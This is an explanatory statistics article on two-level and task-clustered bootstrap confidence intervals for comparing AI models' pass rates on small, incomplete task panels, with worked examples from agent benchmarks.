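# Two-level bootstrap confidence intervals for comparing AI models on small and incomplete task panels

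## Tasks, runs and what an interval on a pass rate claims

A two-level bootstrap confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an AI model's success rate, or for the gap between two models' success rates. An evaluator computes it by resampling test results at two levels, the tasks in the test and the repeated attempts at each task. Evaluators need such ranges because scores vary by chance. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks would have given a different score, and so would new attempts at the same tasks. Both effects are usually small on a test with thousands of questions. Many tests of AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) have far fewer tasks, because each task needs its own environment and each attempt can be long and expensive.

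One recent test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), has ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a washing machine, with ten scored attempts per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It passed all 30 attempts at three of the tasks, but no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the machine. If the same people had chosen ten other household and factory tasks with the same aims, they might have included more easy tasks or more hard ones, which would have raised or lowered the 61%.

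### The vocabulary and a small example

A *task* is one problem with a pass or fail result. A *run* is one independent attempt by a model at one task, with no memory of earlier attempts, and k is the number of runs per task. The *full panel* is all N tasks the evaluation planned to use. The *shared panel* is the n tasks on which both models being compared have results. A model's *pass share* on a task is the fraction of its runs that passed, and its *pass rate* is the average of its pass shares over the tasks, with each task weighted equally. When k is the same for every task, the pass rate equals total passes divided by total runs. When k varies, the two can differ, because dividing total passes by total runs gives a task with forty runs ten times the weight of a task with four.

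Real tests do not always fit these definitions neatly. In the robot test, each attempt at a task uses a new scene, with a different melody or chess puzzle, so the spread among ten attempts reflects both the model's inconsistency and small changes in the task.

This example uses two imaginary models, A and B, and invented numbers small enough to check by hand. The full panel has ten tasks with four runs each. B refused tasks 9 and 10.

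| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, passes out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, passes out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | refused | refused |
| Task difference d_i | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | none | none |

The *task difference* d_i is A's pass share minus B's on task i. On the full panel, A passed 28 of 40 runs, a pass rate of 0.70. On the shared panel of eight tasks, A passed 24 of 32 runs (0.75) and B passed 16 of 32 (0.50). The difference is 0.25, which is also the average of the eight task differences. B has no full-panel rate until someone decides how to count refusals. Comparing A's 0.70 with B's 0.50 would use different sets of tasks for each model, and A did worse on the two tasks that B refused.

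### Intervals, coverage and the ordinary bootstrap

The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluator wants an interval to contain. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a fixed rule. The rule is judged by its *coverage*, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the estimand. If a hundred teams repeated an experiment and each computed a 95% interval by a good rule, about 95 of the intervals would contain the estimand. The 95% is a property of the rule. Any single interval either contains the estimand or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone.

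Most textbook intervals start from the *variance*, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The *standard error* of an estimate, such as a pass rate, is the standard deviation it would show over many repeats of the experiment. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this formula for tests with many questions and sees no need for the bootstrap there unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

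The *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates the same uncertainty by repeated resampling. Suppose A's ten pass shares are written on ten slips of paper in a hat. We draw a slip, note it, put it back, and do this ten times. One such set of draws might give tasks 3, 8, 1, 8, 5, 10, 2, 6, 9 and 4, with task 8 appearing twice and task 7 missing. Its average is 0.625, compared with 0.70 in the real data. We repeat the whole process several thousand times, and the simplest 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the averages. The idea is that the observed slips stand in for the unseen source they came from, so the scatter among redrawn averages approximates the scatter among averages from repeated experiments.

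But "repeating the experiment" could mean that all hundred teams run the same ten tasks again, or that each team assembles ten tasks of its own. The formulas and what the bootstrap resamples depend on which meaning we choose.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

Under the first reading, the estimand is the model's pass rate on exactly these tasks, which is the value the observed rate would approach with endless reruns, and only the runs vary. Under the second, the estimand is the average pass rate over a population of tasks that these tasks represent, and both tasks and runs vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

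The fixed-task reading is clearly right when the tasks tested are the only ones that matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two examples. One is a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the whole aim is to know those questions. The other is famous open problems, where someone who proves P ≠ NP doesn't have to show that they could have proved something else. The fixed-task reading also suits a company that will use a model for ten known jobs and no others.

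An interval that reflects only variation between runs can also suit experiments that compare variants of one system on one set of tasks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker with eight hours of GPU time could improve a hacking agent built on an open model. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver recovers a hidden string, and the agent had twelve runs at each by default. In an appendix, they name runs and tasks as sources of variance but set task variance aside because "the task difficulty distribution is constant for all experiments". Their bootstrap therefore redraws runs within each task 5,000 times and keeps the set of tasks fixed.

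That is sound for judging whether a given modification raised the score on those challenges, but not for much more. Holding the tasks constant keeps an easy set from favoring one variant, but a modification can still help more on some tasks than on others. In the example, A and B faced the same eight tasks, and A's lead still ranges from −0.25 to 1.00. Wei and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% over the baseline and use it to draw a conclusion about how regulators and auditors should assess cyber risk in general. That conclusion depends on the choice of challenges, which intervals from reruns alone don't account for.

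Miller instead supposes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen "super-population". He aims to estimate the mean over that population because it reflects the skill that the test is trying to measure. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to his paper, the conclusions should then generally hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty. This approach suits anyone who is choosing a model for future work and therefore treats the ten tasks as a sample.

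Wang illustrates the difference between the two readings with two deterministic models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun gives identical answers, so the second model is certainly better on those questions, and a fixed-task interval has zero width. But if someone drew a fresh 100 questions, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better in general. Reruns can't reveal this variation because they reuse the same questions. Wang therefore marks as incorrect the run-only intervals in the paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. That verdict is fair if readers take the scores as a measure of command-line ability, as most probably do, but the intervals are correct for those particular tasks.

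NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, does not favor either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but says evaluators should state which one they mean. It also notes, from a comparison of 22 models, that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same data can therefore support the claim that model A beat model B on the benchmark without supporting the claim that A is better at that kind of task.

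### A panel that nobody sampled

Miller assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which is false for most benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks, including 7.0% that used it exclusively, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. A panel of ten agent tasks is even less likely to be a random sample, since a few people probably wrote down tasks that seemed interesting and feasible.

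One can still take the population to be the tasks that the same people, with the same brief and habits, might have written on other days. An interval then describes chance variation within that process. It doesn't measure bias in the process itself, which can be large. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Adding a thousand more questions from that exam would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value.

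In the running example, a small change to the panel changes the difference between A and B, even though the models stay the same. Suppose the panel's author had dropped tasks 1 and 2 as too easy, since both models pass them every time. On the six remaining shared tasks, A would score 0.67 and B 0.33, and the difference would be 0.33 instead of 0.25.

Hand-picking also violates the assumption that tasks are independent draws. If four of the ten tasks come from one code repository, a model that copes with that repository tends to pass all four, so the panel holds less information than ten independent tasks would. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times the naive one. On the other hand, benchmark designers often spread their tasks over topics or difficulty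 levels on purpose (55.2% of the benchmarks in the review used such targeted selection at least in part). Panels built that way would resemble one another more than random draws do, so the random-draw interval is probably somewhat too wide for them.

On a hand-picked panel, then, the population interval is conditional, and its stated 95% coverage is not guaranteed. It is still the better choice for any claim about tasks beyond the panel. Using the run-only interval for such a claim assumes that task choice contributes exactly zero uncertainty, which is about the least believable value available. Evaluators should also explain how they selected the tasks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks authors to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, where the selection was not random, to discuss what that means for the generality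 of their conclusions. Current practice falls short of this; only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Suppose each task has a true pass probability for a given model, the share it would pass in endless runs. These probabilities differ from task to task, and their variance is the *between-task variance*, σ_T². Single runs scatter around the task's own probability, and the average variance of that scatter is the *within-task variance*, σ_W². Averaging k independent runs divides the second by k and leaves the first alone. Averaging over n tasks then divides everything by n:

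Variance of the pass rate = (σ_T² + σ_W²/k) / n

Miller derives the same expression, and for the fixed-task estimand the σ_T² term drops out.

We can calculate both variances for A on the full panel. Its ten pass shares have a variance of 0.122 (the sum of squared distances from 0.70, divided by 9). Part of that is run noise, because four runs only estimate a task's true pass probability. The run variance, σ_W², is each task's pass share times its fail share, averaged over the ten tasks and multiplied by 4/3, which gives 0.133. The 4/3 corrects for four results lying closer to their own average than to the true probability. A quarter of σ_W², 0.033, is the noise in a four-run share, and subtracting it from 0.122 leaves σ_T² = 0.089.

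| Runs per task, k | Standard error for exactly these ten tasks | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.111 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.094 |

At four runs per task, the textbook 95% interval for A's 0.70 is 0.59 to 0.81 under the first reading and 0.48 to 0.92 under the second. The multiplier 1.96 is too small for the second reading with only ten tasks, so that interval should be even wider. Going from four runs per task to a hundred requires 960 more runs and reduces the population standard error from 0.111 to 0.095. The pattern is similar in Miller's example, where the tasks' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of the single-run variance.

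A common shortcut treats all 40 runs as independent observations, which gives a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) = 0.072. This is too small for a claim about the population of tasks and too large for one about the fixed panel. Miller warns against the shortcut because several answers to one question are not independent draws. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the shortcut in its formula for confidence intervals but later gives the correct two-part variance.

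The balance between the two variances has a name, the *intraclass correlation*:

ICC = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_W²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks. For A it is 0.089/0.222, or 0.40. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare configurations of an agent within one task, and gives the formula for an average of k runs as k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC). With four runs and an ICC of 0.40, this is 0.73, so about three quarters of the variance among A's ten observed pass shares reflects real differences between tasks and the rest is due to chance.

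Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much repeated runs reduce uncertainty. NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently and their scores varied more from question to question, so repeating runs would reduce uncertainty less on that test.

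Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC of several agents, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. They read a high ICC as good reliability and suggest trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. That advice is doubtful, because the ICC can rise even when results vary more from run to run. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629, which they present as a dramatic gain in consistency. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and the within-task part is that total times (1 − ICC). The within-task part is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied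 more from run to run. Its ICC was still higher because the variance between questions grew by a larger factor. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, which left its results little room to vary. Their estimator also leaves the run noise inside the between-task variance, which hardly matters at 64 runs but does at four, where A's ICC would come out as 0.48.

### How much runs vary in practice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of how much scores vary between runs. It tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools) and two temperature settings. Each configuration ran ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that automated tests pass, for 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's score varied by 2.2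 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was used.

Those figures are the distance from the lowest to the highest of ten scores, so they shouldn't serve as a margin of error. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is still enough to produce an apparent gain of two or three points when there is no real difference and each system has a single run. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always choose its most probable next word. In one pair of such runs, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed by a phrase. In one run the model went on to search a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

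All ten runs used the same 500 issues, so the differences between them don't reflect the choice of tasks. The reported results still allow a rough estimate of how much that choice matters. DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Squaring that deviation (0.015 as a proportion) and multiplying by 500 gives a within-task variance of about 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so about half of it lies between tasks. On ten tasks of this kind, run noise alone would give a single-run score a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, and the choice of tasks alone would give about the same. Running each task four times would cut the run noise to about 5 points but would not reduce the variation from the choice of tasks.

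For a difference between two models, the formula is the same, except that σ_T² becomes the variance of the true task differences and σ_W² becomes the sum of the two models' within-task variances. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Wang compared many pairs of models task by task and found that the run part of the variance typically exceeds the task part, which makes extra runs more useful for estimating a difference than a single rate. A and B fit this pattern, with a variance of 0.23 within tasks and 0.14 between tasks. But four runs per task reduce the run part to 0.06, so most of the remaining variance comes from how much A's lead varies across the eight tasks.

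## Resampling whole tasks with both models kept together

The bootstrap described earlier, with one slip of paper per task, already captures this variation between tasks. Each slip stands for a task and all its runs, so the runs stay together as a cluster. The method is therefore a *task-clustered bootstrap*. For one model it has five steps:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the n in the panel, putting each back before the next draw.
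2. Keep every run of each task in the draw. A task that comes up twice counts twice.
3. Average the pass shares of these n tasks.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times and store the averages.
5. Sort the averages. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval, and their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error.

For a difference between two models, each slip holds the runs of both:

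1. Keep only the n tasks of the shared panel.
2. Draw n tasks with replacement and keep all the runs of both models for each.
3. Average the task differences d_i of the tasks in the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

Suppose the first draw from the eight shared tasks in the example is 5, 3, 8, 3, 1, 6, 2 and 4. Task 3 counts twice and task 7 is missing. On this draw A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.50, a difference of 0.28.

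Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this bootstrap to test a memory system for agents in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. They say the runs have to stay together because repeated attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment.

The interval includes run noise even though the procedure never resamples runs. Each d_i comes from only four runs per model, so run noise contributes to the variance among the eight values, 0.06 of the total 0.196. Resampling runs within each task as well would add that noise a second time.

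### The example worked four ways

The quickest calculation pools all 32 runs per model as if they were independent:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 32 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 32) = 0.117

The usual interval, 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.117, runs from 0.02 to 0.48. It excludes zero, so an evaluator who used only this interval would report that A is significantly better than B.

The second method treats the task as the unit but ignores the fact that both models faced the same tasks. A's eight pass shares have a variance of 0.125 and B's have a variance of 0.179. Dividing each by eight and adding gives the variance of the difference:

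√(0.125 / 8 + 0.179 / 8) = 0.195

The third is the textbook paired formula, which Miller recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. It uses only the task differences. Their squared distances from 0.25 add up to 1.375:

√(1.375 / 7 / 8) = 0.157

The task-clustered bootstrap comes out slightly lower. With enough repeats its standard error settles at a value that we can calculate directly:

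√(1.375 / 8 / 8) = 0.147

The only change is that the first divisor is 8 instead of 7. The bootstrap treats the eight observed tasks as the whole population, so it leaves out the textbook formula's correction for a small sample. With hundreds of tasks the omission hardly matters, but with eight it makes the standard error about 6% too small.

| Method | Standard error | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors |
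|---|---|---|
| All runs pooled as independent | 0.117 | 0.02 to 0.48 |
| By task, unpaired | 0.195 | −0.13 to 0.63 |
| By task, paired formula | 0.157 | −0.06 to 0.56 |
| Task-clustered bootstrap | 0.147 | −0.04 to 0.54 |

All three task-level intervals include zero. The percentile version of the bootstrap interval does too, but only barely. Eight tasks allow 8⁸ ordered draws, about 16.8 million, few enough to count exactly. Of these, 2.6% have an average below zero, so the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.56. A simulation with a few thousand draws will sometimes put the lower end at exactly zero instead, so no decision should depend on which side of zero it falls.

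The eight tasks therefore don't settle whether A would beat B on new tasks of the same kind, though they do show that A is better on these eight. If only the runs vary, the standard error is √(0.229 / 4 / 8) = 0.085, where 0.229 is the sum of the two models' within-task variances, and the interval is 0.08 to 0.42. As with A's single pass rate, the pooled interval isn't appropriate for either claim.

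Another quick check is to recompute the difference with each task left out in turn. For A and B, the difference falls to 0.14 without task 5 and rises to 0.32 without task 6, so task 5 accounts for a large part of A's lead. This range isn't a confidence interval. *IBBench-Light* (2026), a small evaluation of how models respond to external directives, reports the same kind of range alongside a paired bootstrap over its 12 base tasks.

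### Pairing tasks but not runs

Drawing the same tasks for both models cancels out the difficulty they share. If we drew A's and B's tasks separately, one model might get three copies of task 8, which neither model ever passed, while the other got none. The gap between their scores would then change just because their tasks differed.

The gain depends on the correlation between the two models' pass shares. When the two variances are similar, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by roughly that correlation. For A and B the correlation is 0.36 and the cut is 35%. (Miller's own illustration has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

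Wang compares two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Unpaired resampling showed no meaningful difference between them. When the bootstrap drew the same issues for both, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each issue's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The tasks stayed the same throughout, so the added precision came from pairing and averaging.

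Runs from models A and B are linked only by the task they share. A's first run at task 6 is no more closely connected to B's first run at that task than to B's third. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares what agents did with what they reported, pairs its agents by task because each agent produces its own sequence of actions.

If an evaluator matches the two models' runs by number, the variance of the differences depends on the arbitrary order of the runs. On task 6, A passed two runs of four and B passed three. If both of A's passes are paired with passes by B, the four differences are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with a variance of 0.25. If only one is, they are 0, 1, −1 and −1, with a variance of 0.92. The average difference is −0.25 either way. The correct variance is the sum of the two models' separate run variances, 0.58, which is also the average over all possible orders. Wang's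 estimators treat runs as interchangeable, in effect comparing every run of one model with every run of the other, so they don't depend on the order. This also works when the models have different numbers of runs, such as four per task for A and ten for B.

Pairing individual runs makes sense only when the runs share something across models. For example, if attempt 3 at the toy piano used the same melody for every robot-controlling model, that melody would be a smaller task within the task, and runs could be paired on it.

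### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Leaderboards usually print one interval per model, and readers check whether two intervals overlap. On the shared panel, the usual task-level intervals are 0.51 to 0.99 for A and 0.21 to 0.79 for B. These overlap, and the proper interval for the difference includes zero, so the overlap check happens to give the right answer here.

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the opposite assumption among common misinterpretations and gives an example with two independent estimates. One is 3, with a standard error of 1 and an interval of 1.04 to 4.96. The other is 12, with a standard error of 4 and an interval of 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, but a test of the difference gives P = 0.03, below the conventional threshold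 of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 4²) = 4.1, whereas requiring the intervals not to overlap amounts to using 1 + 4 = 5. That requirement is therefore too strict even when the estimates are not paired.

Comparing the models' separate intervals can fail badly when both models ran the same tasks. Suppose B passed none of its four runs on four tasks and three of four on the other four, while A passed exactly one more run than B on every task. The separate intervals would be 0.10 to 0.65 for B and 0.35 to 0.90 for A, and each would contain the other model's score, even though A leads by 0.25 on all eight tasks. The separate intervals are wide because the tasks differ in difficulty, which doesn't affect A's lead. Readers can't work out the interval for the difference from the separate intervals without knowing the correlation between the two models' task scores, so anyone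 who publishes a comparison should print the interval for the difference.

### Terminal-Bench, and what a failure to separate means

One analyst applied the task-clustered bootstrap to all 325 pairs of agents on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and at least five tries at each. At the usual 5% error rate, that many comparisons would produce about 16 false differences even if every agent were equally good. The analyst therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false findings among the pairs declared different at or below 5%.

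After the correction, about 75 pairs (23%) remained unseparated, including 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbors in the ranking. Neighbors are the hardest to separate because ranking puts the models with the closest scores next to each other, and ranks 5 to 13 spanned only five percentage points, from 67% to 62%.

Treating all 52,104 trials as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be. This is roughly the error expected from the analyst's estimated intraclass correlations (ICC) of 0.5 to 0.8. For a single pass rate with k runs per task, pooling the trials understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × ICC. With five runs, the factor is 3.0 to 4.2, so the standard error should be 1.7 to 2.0 times the pooled one. Agents with more runs per task would need a larger correction.

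The data don't support the analyst's claim that the unseparated pairs are statistically equivalent, or the suggestion that choosing between the top two agents was not worth the effort. An interval that includes zero also includes many other values, some of which may matter to a buyer. To show equivalence, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, say two points either way, and then find that the whole interval lies inside it.

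That standard is hard to meet with 89 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference with one run per task is about √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the pass rate and N is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 65%, this is about 5 points. Even if repeated runs halved the standard error, the confidence interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the estimate, so two agents with identical scores could still differ by several points in true ability.

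Yu and colleagues report a case in which 12 tasks were too few to detect a gain that a larger panel later showed. Their system proposes changes to an agent's memory and accepts one only if a small test shows a clear gain. On 12 tasks with four runs each, one change scored 6.2 points better than the existing memory, with an interval from −8.3 to 22.9, so the system rejected it. On 86 other tasks, the same change later beat the starting memory by 11.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

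Elsewhere they read too much into intervals that include zero. They compared four models with and without the memory system in its empty starting state, and took the results as a sign that it had no systematic effect, rather than a small one they couldn't detect. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four, the estimated gain was 5.2 points with an interval from −1.2 to 11.6, so the effect could be substantial.

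The leaderboard analysis also describes an outdated version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May 2026, with fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. The score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, which is more than the gap between rank 13 and rank 5. A bootstrap over the original tasks could not have accounted for this change, because it resamples the tasks with their faults.

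Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed tasks that the latest models solve five times out of five. This spreads the scores out but does little to help separate the models. In the example, dropping tasks 1 and 2 raises the difference to 0.33, as before, but also raises the standard error from 0.157 to 0.201, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error rises only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7.

### Tasks that come in families

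Tasks from the same template or code repository are not independent draws, so the reason for keeping a task's runs together when resampling also applies to keeping these tasks together.

For a difference between models, the important question is whether the *lead* clusters. A family that is equally hard for both models cancels out. Suppose that tasks 3, 5 and 7, where A has its whole advantage, came from one repository and the other five from five different ones. Miller's clustered formula first adds up the deviations from 0.25 within each family and only then squares them. The three related tasks contribute (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.25)² = 2.25, and the other five contribute 0.50 in total:

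√(2.25 + 0.50) / 8 = 0.207

The same formula with every task as its own family gives a standard error of 0.147 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.54. Grouping tasks by family leaves the estimate at 0.25 but widens the interval to between −0.16 and 0.66. The evidence for A's lead then comes, in effect, from one repository.

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026), a similar change widens the interval for the main result enough to include zero. The paper compares an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model with a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model on 80 test tasks. The tasks are business questions to be answered from a database, and for many of them the right response is to ask for clarification or decline. The agent won on 27 tasks, lost on 8 and tied on 45, for a gain of 0.237. Resampling individual tasks gives an interval from 0.112 to 0.375. But the 80 tasks came from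 only 10 templates, and resampling whole template families gives an interval from −0.125 to 0.562.

The second interval is 2.6 times as wide, about what 12 independent tasks would give. The results by type of question help explain why. The two systems tied on the 32 standard questions and the 8 adversarial ones, where the user asks for a prohibited action. The agent's net lead of 19 tasks came entirely from three other types, including all 8 tasks in which a database column had been renamed or retired. A draw of families that missed those templates would show little or no gain.

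Lee acknowledges the problem and warns that a bootstrap over 10 families is itself unreliable. Lee keeps "outperforms" because the a task-level test was planned before any results were seen, and advises readers to treat the direction of the effect as supported and its size as poorly determined. Keeping to the planned test is good practice, but the advice about direction holds only for templates like those tested, in similar proportions. For new templates the direction is also uncertain, since the wider interval includes losses of up to 12 points.

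*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) follows a better practice by reporting both kinds of interval side by side. The benchmark tests agents that repair software while also looking at it and clicking through it. Each model had three attempts per task, and the bootstrap resampled the tasks 20,000 times, keeping all models' attempts at each task together. The analysis was then repeated by resampling whole families of tasks, with the 36 web tasks in nine groups and the 29 game tasks grouped by their twelve source games. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's lead in success rate, averaged over the three attempts, in percentage points.

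| Tasks | Compared with | Lead | Interval, drawing tasks | Interval, drawing families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | −1.3 to 33.3 |
| Web | Claude Fable 5 | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | 0.0 to 32.5 |
| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.9 | 17.2 to 43.7 | 15.3 to 47.2 |
| Game | Claude Fable 5 | 23.0 | 8.0 to 39.1 | 10.0 to 42.0 |

On the game tasks, resampling families instead of single tasks changes the intervals little, so Astra's lead must be spread fairly evenly over the source games. On the web tasks, the family-level intervals reach zero. Wang and colleagues note that Astra's web advantage over Sol is concentrated in one kind of problem, interactions with a drawing canvas after its geometry has changed. A reader who saw only the task-level intervals would think both leads were equally general.

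The right unit to resample depends on what could have been different about the panel. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboard rankings, describes two possibilities for SWE-bench. If a new edition would keep roughly the same mix of repositories, the evaluator should draw tasks separately within each repository to preserve that mix. If tasks from one repository share features that move results together, the evaluator should treat each repository as a block. Keeping the mix fixed left the study's main summaries intact, while treating repositories as blocks changed the leading tiers of models in some versions of the benchmark. A company that will only use an agent on the repositories it already has can reasonably choose the first method. The second is safer for a claim about code in general, because the repositories are then part of the sample.

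Task families sometimes overlap. *2d-fet-bench* (2026) has 128 transistor-design tasks, some of which share a specification and some a source image. Grouping by specification gives 104 families, and grouping by image gives 82. Linking tasks that share either gives 61 families, the largest of which holds 31 tasks. Because that family is about a quarter of the benchmark, an estimate depends heavily on how many times a draw includes it.

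One way to choose the resampling level is to try several and see where the interval stops growing. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did this for models that predict what happens next in a video. Its 27,000 trials came from 704 videos, or about 38 trials per video. Resampling whole videos accounted for nearly all of the dependence, and coarser groups only widened the intervals further. This method works with hundreds of videos, but with ten families the interval's width is so uncertain that a change from one level to the next may be chance. Knowledge of how the tasks were written is then the better guide.

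When families differ in size, the number of tasks varies from draw to draw. CUA-SWE and *2d-fet-bench* both divide by the number of tasks in the draw, so each task keeps the same weight. Averaging the family averages instead would give a task in a small family more weight than one in a large family, and would estimate a different quantity.

### Unequal numbers of runs

Weights also matter when some tasks have more runs than others, for example because an evaluator repeated the cheap tasks or investigated a suspicious failure. Suppose someone ran A another 16 times on task 8 and it failed every time. A's pass share on task 8 is still zero, so its pass rate on the shared panel is still 0.75. But A has now passed 24 of 48 runs, so the extra runs on one task have lowered its pooled rate to 0.50, the same as B's, and erased its lead.

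The average of pass shares estimates how A would do on a task picked at random, while the pooled figure estimates how often a run picked at random from this log would pass. The pooled figure can be useful if the number of runs reflects how often each kind of job comes up in practice, but run counts usually reflect budgets, crashes and which tasks people were curious about.

After drawing whole tasks, the evaluator still has to choose how to weight them when averaging each draw. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) averages over all the matched results in the drawn tasks, so a task with more results counts for more. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* first combines the results within each software issue. In one analysis, it has 284 results from 72 issues and draws 72 issues with equal weight. The Terminal-Bench analyst also weighted tasks equally, because the number of trials per task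 varied widely. Either weighting can give a sound interval for its own estimand if the estimate and every redrawn average use the same weights.

Weighting tasks equally reduces precision. A task with a single run contributes a pass share of either 0 or 1, and that noisy value counts as much as a share from twenty runs. The task-clustered bootstrap reflects the extra noise because noisier shares vary more across tasks. Evaluators who can do more runs should therefore add them to the tasks that have the fewest.

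## Resampling tasks and then runs

The task-clustered bootstrap never changes a task's pass share. In the example, A's share on task 6 is 0.50 every time the task comes up, even though four new runs could easily have given 0.25 or 0.75. The *two-level bootstrap* tries to imitate this by redrawing the runs too:

1. Draw n tasks with replacement from the n in the shared panel.
2. For each task drawn, draw k runs with replacement from A's k runs at that task, and separately k from B's. If the numbers of runs differ, draw as many as the model has there.
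3. Treat a task that comes up twice as two tasks, each with its own redrawn runs.
4. Average the task differences computed from the redrawn runs.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The earlier draw of tasks 5, 3, 8, 3, 1, 6, 2 and 4 had an average difference of 0.28. B passed one of its four runs on task 3. Redrawing those runs might give two passes for the first copy of task 3 and none for the second, changing their differences from 0.75 each to 0.50 and 1.00. If A also gains one pass on task 6 and one on task 4, the average rises to 0.34. The differences on tasks 1, 2, 5 and 8 never change when we redraw runs, because each model either passed all four runs or failed all four.

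For ordinary agent evaluations, resampling runs after resampling tasks usually makes the interval too wide, because the observed pass rates already contain run-to-run noise.

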